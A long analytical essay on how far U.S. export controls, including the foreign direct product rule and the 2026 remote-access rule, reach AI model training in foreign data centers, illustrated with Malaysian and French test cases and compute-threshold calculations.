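# How far extraterritorial jurisdiction can reach the training of AI models abroad

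## Background: jurisdiction over goods, people and conduct abroad

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's claim to regulate or punish conduct outside its own territory. States make such claims when they tax citizens who live overseas or prosecute foreign cartels that raise prices at home. Since 2022 the United States has increasingly made such a claim over artificial intelligence, using its export rules for advanced computer chips to influence who may train large AI models in other countries, and on what terms. American companies design most of these chips, which remain subject to U.S. law even after a firm in Malaysia or France has bought and installed them. How much control this gives the United States over foreign training is both a legal and a practical question.

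### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds, according to what the state is doing. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, quotes the definitions in the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's summary of U.S. foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mostly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply with it.

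A state can make many rules for people abroad, provided it has a real connection to the matter, such as the person's nationality or a threat to its own security. Lawyers disagree about which connections are good enough. Enforcement is much more closely tied to territory. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) explains that even a state entitled to make a rule must take another state's consent into account when enforcing the rule or holding court on that state's soil. This is because sovereign states are equal. If American agents could raid a Paris data center whenever someone there broke an American rule, France would have little authority over its own territory. So a U.S. official who wants a server in Paris seized normally has to persuade the French authorities to do it.

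The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, more or less works within this limit. Congress has authorized the Commerce Department to investigate abroad, to check foreign buyers before it grants a license, and to verify after shipment that goods are where they should be. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* commits its officers to follow the host country's laws while they do so, but only "to the extent possible".

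A state can also act at home against someone who is abroad. The United States, for example, can fine a foreign firm that has American assets, arrest an executive who lands in New York, or block sales to the firm. Oxman observes that passing a statute can itself draw diplomatic protest, because it implies a threat of enforcement. The threat is sometimes explicit. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule on rented computing power that took effect on November 19, 2026, BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter licensing for chips, which the United States can impose from its own territory.

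A foreign operator's need for American chips blurs the line between prescribing a rule and enforcing it. A data center operator that needs the next generation of those chips has a strong reason to obey a rule that no American official could enforce on its premises. That reason is much weaker for an operator that needs nothing more from the United States. The operator's own government may also demand the opposite of what the U.S. rule requires. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that complying with U.S. export rules does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law, or vice versa.

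### Rules that attach to an item

U.S. export control applies mainly to items, and it continues to apply when those items change hands. Most regulation instead applies to a place or a person. A factory must meet the emissions standards of the country it is in, and a bank must follow the rules of the state that licensed it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the statute behind U.S. export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) discusses it alongside the State Department's controls on weapons and the Treasury's economic sanctions. Under ECRA, BIS writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it claims authority over any item "subject to the EAR". According to BIS, that includes everything located in the United States and every item of U.S. origin, wherever in the world it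 is. It also includes many foreign-made goods whose controlled U.S. content exceeds a threshold, usually 25 percent of the item's value, or 10 percent if the item is going to one of a few embargoed countries. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also covers certain goods made abroad with U.S. technology, software or equipment, depending on what went into them, what they are, and where or to whom they are going.

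Shipping a server full of AI chips from California to Singapore is an export. If a Singapore distributor then ships it to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a movement of a controlled item between two foreign countries. BIS defines a third category, the in-country transfer, as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. The Malaysian owner makes one by selling the server to another firm in Malaysia. Under the wording of the definition, the owner may also make one by keeping the server where it is and using it for something else. Much of the American claim over training abroad depends on a change of use counting as a transfer, because renting out a chip does not move it.

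A foreign company can therefore break U.S. law without dealing with any American. In *Out of Control*, Teter gives the example of a European carmaker that may not ship a sedan to certain blacklisted companies, even if no American has had contact with the car and it has never been on American soil. The rule applies because modern cars contain chips, and chip factories nearly everywhere use some American equipment. Teter thinks this version of the rule has drifted far from national security, but the same legal mechanism reaches an AI chip in a foreign data center.

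Being subject to the EAR does not mean that a license is needed. Most everyday goods can go to most places without one. BIS requires a license, which is its permission for a particular transaction, on several different grounds:

- **What the item is.** The Commerce Control List describes sensitive goods under classification numbers (ECCNs). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. BIS sorts chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.
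- **Where it is going.** BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, China among them.
- **Who will get it.** The Entity List names foreign parties, such as the Chinese electronics company Huawei, to whom exports need a license.
- **What it is for.** An end-use control applies because of the purpose, even if the item could otherwise go to that country freely. These controls usually depend on "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. A seller who looks away is not safe.

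The controls on AI chips also depend on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, has needed a license to receive advanced chips even at a site outside those countries, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. So a Chinese company cannot get around the controls by opening a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and having chips shipped there.

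BIS decides license applications under a stated policy, which can be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review, and the policy can change quickly. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, January 2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. One condition requires the recipient to screen its customers so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely. A license can thus regulate what a foreign company does with a chip long after delivery, and the company agrees to this in order to get the chip.

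### Why chips became the point of control

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of data through it and adjusts the weights a little each time. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision, would need about 317 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need just under twelve days, though in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Developers therefore train such models in data centers, with thousands of chips in one place or a few closely linked places, very fast connections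 between them, and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

A developer does not have to own any of this, because cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. The customer sends code and data over a network, the chips run the training wherever they are, and the customer downloads the finished weights.

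Governments that want to influence training could in principle try to control the data, algorithms or weights, but these are all information and easy to copy. Ansari describes compute, by contrast, as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. A large training run needs buildings and power, which are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Operations can be counted, so a law can set a threshold, although the regulators who have tried this so far rely on developers' self-reported figures.

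The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that developers outside China use for large training runs. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using American equipment and design software and lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that can attach conditions to the American part of that chain can attach them to almost the whole world's supply of top-end chips. That position probably won't last. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls workable is already getting shorter, and lists more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites among the threats to such controls.

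### Denial and safety

Existing chip controls have a different purpose from those proposed against dangerous AI, and this affects how the existing rules are designed. Advocates of the proposed controls often write as though the existing rules were an early version of them.

These rules are meant to keep computing power from a rival state. BIS has described its chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule of November 2026 as a way to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The stated goal in the rule's text, which follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence," is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models.

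The other possible purpose is safety, which means preventing anyone, including allies, from training a model that could do catastrophic harm. A safety rule would have to target training runs, whereas denial rules target particular people. The remote access rule adds Malaysia and four other countries to the places where advanced chips need a license, but it exempts companies with U.S. headquarters if the exporter files reports. BIS lists dangerous uses of advanced models, including improving weapons of mass destruction, yet the license requirement depends on whose computing power it is. An American company could train a far more dangerous model in the same building without triggering it. A chip rule can distinguish between uses, at least on paper, since BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and posts for social media users, because it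 does not see the same threat in them.

Denial can partly succeed, since a rival that gets half the chips two years late is worse off than it would have been. Safety in the strict sense requires complete success, because one dangerous model trained in one uncooperative country may be enough to cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, is the closest the United States has come to a chip rule with a safety element. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. Even so, it was mostly a way to decide whom to trust with American technology. Industry and allied governments protested, and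 in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The remote access rule formally rescinds most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Two test cases

Two hypothetical cases help to show how far denial rules could serve the purpose of safety.

In the Malaysian case, a developer with headquarters in China trains a large model on Nvidia chips that it rents in a Malaysian data center, which a local company owns and runs. The developer rents the chips because the headquarters rule would require a license to ship them to it in Malaysia, just as in Shanghai, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of May 31 that this requirement still applied. Real companies have been in this position. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how, until the remote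 access rule, a Chinese firm that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. Under the new rule, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license, so American law puts a duty on a Malaysian company in Malaysia in order to stop a Chinese one.

In the French case, a developer headquartered in France trains a model in its own data center there, on Nvidia chips it bought lawfully. Experts in several countries judge the model dangerous, for example because it could help an amateur produce a pathogen. The developer has no Chinese owner or customer and is not on the Entity List. The chips are still subject to the EAR because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS has kept the worldwide scope of the product rule for advanced chips. But none of the grounds for requiring a license described above applies. BIS would have to create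 a new one, and France would probably have to agree before anyone could enforce it there. Washington could threaten to cut off the developer's supply of new chips, but the developer already has the chips it needs for this model.

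## How the foreign direct product rule reaches a chip made abroad

In both test cases the chips were made in Taiwan and may never have entered the United States. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), section 734.9 of the EAR, which can apply even to goods that contain no American parts.

In April 2026, BIS had thirteen versions of the foreign direct product rule in force, counting the three tied to the Entity List separately. The items they cover range from satellite parts to goods bound for Iran. Only a few versions matter for AI training, and all thirteen work in roughly the same way.

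### Product, inputs and destination

To find out whether a version of the foreign direct product rule applies, an exporter has to establish what the foreign-made item is, what its maker used to produce it, and where or to whom it is going. The item comes under U.S. control only if all three answers fit the same version.

Most versions of the rule cover only products that BIS specifically lists on the Commerce Control List. The advanced computing version, which matters most here, covers the chips in ECCN 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the technology for making either, and certain chips and computers that BIS lists under other numbers. A data-center chip enters the top tier of 3A090 at a TPP of 4,800, and an Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

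Either of two kinds of input is enough for a foreign-made chip to qualify. The first is information, and a chip qualifies this way if it is the "direct product" of technology or software in certain listed categories. The EAR defines a direct product as the immediate product of using that technology or software. "Technology" here means information such as a chip's design files, and "software" includes the programs engineers use to lay out circuits.

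A chip also qualifies if it comes from "a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant" that is itself the direct product of listed U.S.-origin technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment "essential to the 'production' of an item", expressly including testing equipment. The equipment can come from any country, so a Japanese or Dutch machine counts if its maker built it with the listed American technology. One such machine is enough if it is essential to production. Teter describes this as a "contamination" principle, since a tangential American input brings in everything the factory makes with it.

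The rule can also apply when the technology behind a product is foreign. According to BIS's *General Prohibition No. 3*, a 2020 list of questions to help companies apply the version of the rule aimed at Huawei, foreign technology can be subject to the EAR because of its own American content or because it is itself a direct product. For example, if a British firm designs an advanced AI chip with American layout software, the design can be subject to the EAR, and so can a chip that a factory makes from it.

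The destination test varies most from one version to another. Some versions apply to shipments to particular countries, others to particular companies or uses, and they usually require the shipper to have "knowledge". In the advanced computing version, the test is met if the seller knows that the item is "destined to any location worldwide". This covers every chip sold, so the test no longer excludes anything.

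### From Cold War goods to every AI chip

The United States first adopted the rule in 1959, for sensitive goods that foreigners made with American technology. According to Teter, it covered military items and satellites until 2019 without much controversy. In those years, the rule applied only if the product was sensitive in itself, its maker had used controlled U.S. technology, and it was going to a country of concern. The version known as the national security rule still works this way.

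BIS made the big change to the rule because of Huawei. It had put the company on the Entity List in 2019, but chipmakers in Asia could keep making Huawei's chips because a chip made in Taiwan was mostly outside the EAR. In 2020 BIS wrote a version for Huawei and its affiliates, which are marked with a "footnote 1" on the Entity List. This version covers any type of product, from phone components to processors, if the inputs match and a footnote 1 company is a party to the sale. It also covers finished and unfinished wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. The American disk-drive maker Seagate later paid a $300 million penalty under this version for sales to Huawei.

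BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) then combined two provisions of the rule in section 734.9, in the part of the EAR that deals with scope. One had been among the EAR's general prohibitions and the other in a footnote to the Entity List. BIS wanted to make clear that the rule determines only whether a foreign item is subject to the EAR, not whether it needs a license.

BIS added the AI versions of the rule in October 2022. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (BIS, 2024) explains that they were needed because manufacturers outside the United States make many of the advanced chips with U.S. software, technology or tools. An ordinary export rule would not have covered those chips. The additions were a supercomputer version and an advanced computing version, which at that time covered chips going to China or to certain entities there. BIS also expanded an Entity List version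 to cover any product going to listed Chinese parties marked with a different footnote.

The supercomputer version of the rule comes closest to regulating training facilities. It applies to any type of product that will be used to build, run or maintain a supercomputer in China or Macau, provided the product's inputs match those the rule specifies. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within a limited volume. A few thousand H100s exceed the 32-bit threshold, so a large AI cluster would usually count. This version does not cover supercomputers elsewhere, such as a data center in Malaysia.

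In October 2023 BIS changed the performance thresholds for chips and extended the controls to more countries, including Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates but not Malaysia. In December 2024 it added two versions of the rule for chipmaking machines. These can apply to a foreign machine simply because it contains a chip from a factory with U.S.-derived equipment, although BIS exempted equipment makers in certain allied countries. This is somewhat circular, because the foreign chip itself falls under the EAR through the use of machines made with American technology.

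The last step was the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the advanced computing version from a list of destinations to the whole world. BIS never enforced that rule, but the worldwide wording stayed in the regulations after the rescission of November 2026, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

| Version | Foreign-made products it covers | Where or to whom they are going |
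|---|---|---|
| National security (from 1959) | Goods that BIS controls for national security reasons | China, Russia and other countries of concern; embargoed countries |
| Entity List, footnote 1 (2020) | Any type | Huawei and its affiliates |
| Entity List, footnote 4 (widened 2022) | Any type | Other listed Chinese parties |
| Advanced computing (2022) | Advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them | At first China; anywhere since January 2025 |
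| Supercomputer (2022) | Any type | Supercomputers in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Specified machines | D:5 countries and Macau |
| Entity List, footnote 5 (2024) | A wider range of machines | Listed companies, and advanced chip factories in D:5 countries or Macau |

### One GPU, from California to Malaysia

Suppose engineers in California design a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. Their design files are subject to the EAR because everything in the United States is. Sending the files to a factory in Taiwan is an export, even though nothing physical moves.

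As soon as the Taiwanese factory makes the chip, the chip is subject to the EAR under the FDPR. It meets the product test because it falls under 3A090. It meets the input test in two ways, because it is the direct product of controlled technology (the Californian design) and because it comes from a plant whose essential equipment includes American machines. The machines alone would be enough, even if a French company had designed the chip with French software. The destination test covers the whole world, so the chip meets it wherever it is sent.

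A contract manufacturer works from other people's designs, so it may not know exactly what a chip is for. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in the top tier of 3A090 when a factory or packaging company ships them. An April 2026 rule in the *Federal Register* describes the ways to overcome the presumption, such as showing that BIS has approved the designer. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule narrowed those options for companies handling other designers' chips, depending on where the designer is located or where its parent is headquartered.

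Next, a company in Mexico builds eight of the chips into a server. The server is a new foreign-made product, in category 4A090, and whether the rule covers it depends on what the company used to make it. Listed American software would be enough, and so would essential test equipment built with listed American technology. If the company used neither, it might argue that the rule does not cover the server. BIS seems to have expected this argument, because the advanced computing version of the rule also covers a chip whose seller knows that it will go into a "computer" bound for anywhere in the world. So the rule covers the chip's maker and seller before the server exists, and the assembler receives chips that are already covered.

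The Mexican company sells the server to a reseller in Singapore. This is a reexport even though neither party is American and the reseller now owns the server. The reseller may not know the server's history, so BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can state that an item would be subject to the EAR in certain later sales. The certificate is optional, and having one does not complete a company's checks. BIS can also tell a particular company directly that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, orally if necessary, as long as written notice follows within two working days.

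Finally, the reseller ships the server to a data center in Malaysia. This is another reexport, and under the remote access rule it now needs a license unless the exemption for U.S.-headquartered companies applies. The server stays subject to the EAR after it is installed.

### Counting American content

BIS's older way to claim jurisdiction over a foreign-made product is the de minimis rule, which covers products whose controlled American content exceeds a threshold, usually 25 percent of their value. Suppose the Mexican server sells for $300,000, including $240,000 for its eight Taiwanese-made GPUs and $45,000 for controlled U.S.-origin parts (these prices are invented). If the GPUs do not count as U.S.-origin because a Taiwanese factory made them, the American share is 15 percent. The server would then fall outside the EAR if shipped to Malaysia but inside it if shipped to Iran, where the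 threshold is 10 percent.

The FDPR does not depend on a product's share of American content. A server with no American content could still be covered because of the tools and software used to make it. Either rule can bring a product under US jurisdiction, so a company whose product passes the de minimis calculation also has to check it against the FDPR in section 734.9.

The de minimis rule is also easier to plan around. The company that ships the product calculates the percentage itself, keeps the records, and can lower the percentage by buying parts elsewhere, which is much simpler than replacing the machines in a chip factory. BIS has been limiting use of the rule in the areas it cares most about. It sets no de minimis threshold for certain chipmaking machines that contain a U.S.-origin chip and are going to China. Morrison Foerster reports that companies also cannot rely on the rule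 under the new control on data centers if they know of a prohibited use.

### Where the chain breaks

The advanced computing version does not cover chips too weak to be on the list. A developer could in principle train a large model on a great many of these chips, though this would take more electricity, more space and more time moving data between them. BIS could still reach the chips through another version if the buyer were on the Entity List, but a French developer is not.

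A chip also falls outside the FDPR if nobody used listed American technology, software or equipment to make it. This is hard to achieve at present, because the designers would need layout software with no American origins, and every essential machine in the factory, including the testers, would have to meet the same condition. The Chinese government is trying to build what BIS's 2024 rule describes as an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry, and that year's equipment versions of the FDPR are partly an attempt to delay this. If China succeeds, the FDPR will stop covering the chips that its factories make.

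China's best chips are probably subject to American law. Huawei designs the Ascend, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's data-center chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes it in factories that contain American equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on May 13, 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned industry that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models, risks violating U.S. export controls. Violators can face penalties including prison, fines and the loss of export privileges.

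Using a Chinese chip could break American law under General Prohibition Ten, a provision of the EAR that forbids people to buy, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has already violated the rules in connection with it. BIS reasoned that Huawei or its suppliers had probably used American software or equipment to make the Ascend, which makes the chip subject to the EAR, and that they had probably needed a license at some stage and probably not got one. Now that BIS has announced this, anyone who uses the chip will find it hard to claim not to have known. On this reasoning, a Malaysian company that trains a model on Ascends in its own building could be breaking U.S. law, even with no American company or Nvidia chip involved.

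This argument is weak because several of its steps are only probable. BIS cannot inspect SMIC's production lines, and a prosecutor would have to prove both the earlier violation and the user's knowledge of it. BIS seems to have been unsure how strong a claim to make. It first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates U.S. controls, then within days changed this to a warning about risk. The warning could still matter to a Malaysian operator that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but a Chinese company that uses Ascends in China has much less to lose, since it already cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips.

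It is hard to tell how much training already runs on Chinese chips. In April 2025, Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 8,192 Ascend processors and 13.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.07 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold. In January 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware.

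But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had tried to train its next model on Ascends and returned to Nvidia chips after technical problems. None of these reports gives a share of the total, and all of them are old for this industry. Chinese companies also have good reason to advertise what they train on domestic chips and to keep quiet about Nvidia chips they should not have. Still, a training run of 10^25 operations on chips over which BIS can claim jurisdiction only on paper has been possible since at least 2025.

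### The two cases

In the Malaysian case, the FDPR gives BIS jurisdiction over every Nvidia chip in the data center, whoever owns the building. This would be true even if the operator had bought the chips third-hand from a company that didn't know about the EAR. But the Chinese developer never takes possession of the chips, and nothing in section 734.9 forbids the operator from renting them out.

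The French case depends more on the worldwide scope. Before January 2025, the advanced computing version did not cover a chip that went straight from Taiwan to a French company for its own use, so BIS would have needed another basis for jurisdiction, such as enough American parts in the server. It no longer needs one. BIS would still have jurisdiction if the French developer switched to a European-designed chip made in a factory with American equipment.

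When the foreign direct product rule reaches a chip made abroad, it gives BIS jurisdiction only over the chip. The test is how the chip was made, so it applies equally whether the owner uses the chip to train a dangerous model or to forecast the weather. BIS did write one version of the rule that covered model weights, which are the result of training, but the remote access rule removed the product category that version depended on. To constrain the training itself, BIS has to attach a license requirement to what the data center does with its chips.

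## License rules for what a foreign data center does with its chips

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about how its rules apply, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that until November 2026 a data center could therefore give customers remote access to chips that it would have needed a license to ship to them.

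The position makes sense if export control is about moving things. The EAR covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these, only the results of its own computation. BIS took a similar view of software that a company hosts on an American server. It did not treat foreigners' remote use of the software as an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

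By late 2023 this had produced a strange result. A Chinese company needed a license to put a single H100 in its own office in Kuala Lumpur, but none to rent ten thousand of them from a Malaysian company across the road. The guidance of May 31, 2026 dealt only with the purchase, and lawyers described it as more of a clarification than a new curb, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

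In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, including chip rental, but Gear Live reported that the Senate had still not voted by the summer. Also in January, the administration reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals about U.S. goals.

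### The training guidance of May 2025

BIS first tried to regulate AI training on rented chips through rules it already had. On May 13, 2025, it published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, relying on the EAR's end-use controls for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. It warned that training a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country could serve those purposes.

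BIS described three situations in which someone might need a license if they knew that an AI model was for a weapons or military-intelligence use. A supplier might ship advanced chips to a foreign cloud company, knowing that the company will use them to train the model. A cloud company that already has the chips might start training the model on them, which would be an in-country transfer. Or a U.S. person might help with the training, since some of the weapons rules also apply to what U.S. persons do. Knowing only that a Chinese company had ordered the model was not enough.

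That condition made the guidance weak against commercial developers. A general-purpose language model that writes advertisements can also summarize intercepted messages for an intelligence service, but a Malaysian operator renting chips to the maker of a shopping app would rarely have evidence of the intelligence use. The guidance probably made careful operators nervous, and it gave BIS an argument against a provider that worked openly with the Chinese military. In it, BIS also stated publicly that the purpose of a training run could decide whether a foreign data center needed an American license.

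### How section 744.24 works

The remote access rule closes most of the gap without classifying a login as an export. Section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer a *chip* if the party doing so knows that the chip will go into a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to certain customers. The license is for moving the chip or changing its use, and the rental of computing power is the reason for the requirement. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of a post by the research firm of that name, wrongly describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that BIS has materially narrowed its old position but has not entirely overturned it.

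This design does not cover chips that stay in the United States. In-country transfers happen only within foreign countries, so moving a chip from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia involves none of the three transactions. Section 744.24 seems not to apply to a Chinese developer renting that chip, although it would apply to the same rental in Malaysia.

The control covers the chips in ECCN 3A090 and the computers in 4A090, wherever they are, and the related software and technology. It also covers certain products that BIS lists elsewhere because they contain encryption. Morrison Foerster notes that the control leaves out high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside a GPU and feed it data.

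**Knowledge.** The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. For example, a distributor selling servers to a new data center in Malaysia knows that a Chinese developer will use them if the operator's business plan names one as its main tenant. If the operator has no tenants yet and promises to serve "enterprise customers in Asia", the distributor may not know who will use the servers, but it still has to investigate. BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

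The operator is in a much better position to know than the distributor, because it signs the contracts and sends the invoices. Even so, it may see only the name on an account, and a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in Singapore. BIS tried to deal with this by covering "direct or indirect" access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company. That wording makes the arrangement unlawful without a license if the operator knows about it, but it doesn't help the operator find out.

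**Customers.** The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. A Singapore startup with a Chinese minority investor would normally fall outside the license requirement, although the operator would have to look into the investor first. The nationality of the startup's engineers doesn't matter. A Chinese company might escape the rule by genuinely moving its headquarters abroad, if no parent company remained in China.

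**Volume.** The requirement starts when covered customers have access to more than 12,000,000 units of TPP, so a very large data center can serve them without a license if it keeps their share small enough. BIS's explanation refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to access for "companies". The difference matters to an operator with ten small Chinese customers, each renting 300 H100s, because their combined access would exceed the limit even though no single customer would come close.

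To prevent operators from dividing a large service among several buildings, BIS also adds up the access that customers get across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if a network lets them pool resources, divide up work and copy data as though they were one facility. This definition fits a cloud company with several sites in one region better than it fits a developer who rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and connects them itself, using training methods that tolerate slow links between sites. Each operator would be under the limit and might not know about the other nine.

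**Changes after delivery.** The license requirement also applies if a data center begins a covered service after receiving the chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 4,000 H100s to serve local banks. In April it rents 500 to a Chinese developer, which is under the limit. In June it rents the same developer another 300, which takes the total over the limit, so it now needs a license even though no chips have moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company holding the chips was not a party to the original sale, as when an operator buys its servers second-hand from a bankrupt competitor.

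These rules depend on treating a change of use as an in-country transfer. An owner that takes on a new tenant has, in effect, made a "transfer" to itself, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

Companies lose the benefit of the de minimis rule for American content if anyone in the supply chain knew of a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. A foreign company does not escape the control by building U.S.-origin chips into something larger, such as a prefabricated data-center module.

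BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which are a large part of what Chinese retail and social media companies do with GPUs abroad. But the same cluster can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the operator would then need a license for the change of use. Recommender systems have also started to include large language models, so operators will want to know how much of a system can be a language model before it loses the exemption.

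BIS reviews applications case by case. The text may change, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but is open to comment until January 19, 2027. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

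### What twelve million TPP can train

Because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, the limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals 750,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 7.5 × 10^17. The most common data-center version of the H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero.) The limit therefore allows about 760 chips, or 95 servers of eight GPUs each. Together they draw roughly a megawatt, while large AI data centers now draw hundreds of megawatts.

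Chips run below their peak speed during training. If they reach 40 percent of it, a cluster exactly at the limit performs 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by that rate gives the time it would take. Some developers do much of their training at 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed without changing the TPP.

| Training compute (operations) | Time at 16 bits | Time at 8 bits |
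|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10^24 | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 | about a year | about six months |
| 10^26 | more than ten years | more than five years |

So a customer just under the limit can comfortably train a model using 10^24 operations, and can slowly train one using 10^25, the EU's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same TPP and slower connections. That cluster was about 2.7 times the limit, and a developer with 760 of the chips could have done the same run in about five months.

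TPP measures speed, so the limit doesn't depend on how long the customer keeps the chips. A developer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit and can perform about 5 × 10^22 operations. One that rents 700 for three years stays under it and can perform about 2.6 × 10^25, about 500 times as many. Few developers would want to wait three years, because the model would be out of date when it was finished. But if BIS were concerned only with training, a limit on total operations would have treated the two customers more sensibly.

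BIS also wants to restrict the running of advanced models. A limit on speed is reasonable for that purpose, since a company that runs a model for millions of users needs many chips at once. But running a model is easier to divide than training one. Each user request is a separate small job, so a company can spread requests over many modest clusters with different owners, while the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. This may be why SemiAnalysis, as AIAIAI.FYI reports, expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models overseas.

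### Services that began before the rule

Many data centers were already serving Chinese customers when the rule came out. Those that were above the limit have 90 days, from November 19, 2026, to February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS separately gave some shipments already on their way about a month to arrive.

BIS threatens future restrictions, which seems to reflect a limit of licensing. An operator that installed its chips in 2025 and has served the same Chinese customer ever since has made no new exports or changes. BIS has no new transaction to license, so it relies on the operator's need for the next generation of chips.

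BIS also makes claims about whether earlier deployments with Chinese remote users were lawful, which Morrison Foerster describes as significant but contestable. An operator would likely reply that it had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS's best answer would probably be that those opinions were about the rental service and didn't cover shipping chips without a license to a data center built for a customer that could not have received the chips itself. But BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which makes it harder to argue that the existing controls already went that far.

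### A second license for five countries

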